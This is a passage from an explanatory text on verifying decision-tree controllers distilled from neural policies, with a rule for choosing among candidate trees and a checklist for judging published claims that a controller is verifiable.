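The tolerance means something different for safety than for comfort or speed. If the value is the probability of avoiding a crash, ε = 0.01 allows up to one additional crash per 100 runs on average. A guarantee that no run can fail requires ε = 0 for the safety claim, with any tolerance applied to a separate performance goal. The method also requires a finite model, so a physical system must first be divided into a grid, which grows with the number of state variables as the previous section described. In states that the tree leaves open, the controller picks an available action at random, which an engineer may not want in a real machine.

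### A rule for choosing

The curve can be turned into a decision as follows.

The minimum return should be set from what the task requires, before looking at any results. Trees below it are ruled out, as are trees for which simulation found a failure. The best remaining tree is the one with the most proved steps, and size matters only for breaking ties. Adding leaves can stop once two successive doublings of the leaf cap improve neither the return nor the number of proved steps.

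If the search finds failures in every tree, changing the size is unlikely to help. In König and colleagues' sweep, sampling found failures in 20 of the 21 trees, under every leaf cap from 2 to 128. Better options are a different teacher, a reward that punishes the failure more, or fine-tuning from the verifier's alarms. If the search finds no failures in some good trees but the verifier times out on all of them, a smaller tree is only one of the remedies for time-outs.

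If a designer trains 100 trees and the verifier proves one safe, the proof is as valid as if that tree had been the first attempt. But trying many trees makes a test score less reliable, so the chosen tree's return still needs a fresh measurement. Any later edit to the tree, including further fine-tuning, requires a new proof unless the edit leaves every action unchanged.

The designer also has to decide which controller will run. If the tree will run, its return and the number of steps proved matter, and agreement with the network is only a training aid. A proof about an approximate tree carries over to the network only if their agreement is extremely high, so the curve is of little use when the network will run.

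### Judging someone else's claim

A claim that a policy is "verifiable" usually combines a score, a size and a proof. These can come from different trees, tasks or horizons, so it helps to check that all three apply to the same controller.

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does the score belong to the tree in the proof? | Bastani and colleagues' large half-cheetah tree has a high return and no proof. Their loop proofs are about trees with at most a few dozen nodes. |
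| How does the horizon compare with the length of the task? | A 10-step proof can miss failures that come later in a 200-step run. |
| How large is the start set? | A proof from a tiny box says nothing about starts outside it. |
| Which model does the proof use? | Linear or polynomial approximations are accurate only near the point where someone made them. |
| How many trees did the researchers try, and what happened to the time-outs? | König and colleagues' main cart-pole experiment left out 13 seeds that ran out of memory before a verdict. |
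| Is the guarantee about all runs or about a probability? | Probabilistic methods gain scale by sampling runs or propagating probability bounds, and Marzari and colleagues note that they offer formal confidence rather than absolute safety. |

One proved tree is enough to deploy that tree. A claim about the method, such as that distillation "yields verifiable controllers", also needs the number of trees tried and the success rate over all seeds and size caps, including time-outs.

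Bastani and colleagues extracted a 3-node cart-pole tree with a perfect score and verified it in 1.5 seconds, but the proof covers only 10 steps of a 200-step task, uses a linear approximation and concerns only the pole's angle. To find out whether such a tree can balance the pole for a whole run, a reader should ask for the same tree's result at 200 steps on the nonlinear equations. If verification times out at step 90, the result is still useful, as long as the report gives the step number and doesn't call the tree safe.
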